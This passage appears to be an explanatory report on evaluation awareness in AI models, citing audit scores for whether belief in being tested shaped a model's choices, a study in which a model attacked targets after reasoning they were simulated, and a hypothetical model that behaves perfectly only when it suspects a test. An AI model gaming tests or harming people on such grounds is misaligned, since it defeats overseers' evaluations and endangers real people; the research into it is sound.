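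Anthropic's own assessment tries to look at more than what the model writes. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that an internal belief about being tested appears to have shaped a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are more worrying than rates of voiced suspicion because they concern choices, but they depend on how the judge reads internal signals. They also don't show whether the belief made the model behave better or worse.

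Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation and found that the model often justified attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other providers. Believing in a simulation went along with worse behavior here, so a tester who dismissed such cases as artificial would ignore real evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating them as important signs of misalignment.

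In the opposite case, an imitator would behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test. If it suspected 96% of tests, exposing it would take 25 times as many tests as if it suspected none. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August before the release of Mythos 5.2, argues that severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it argues instead that the expected harm is low. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.
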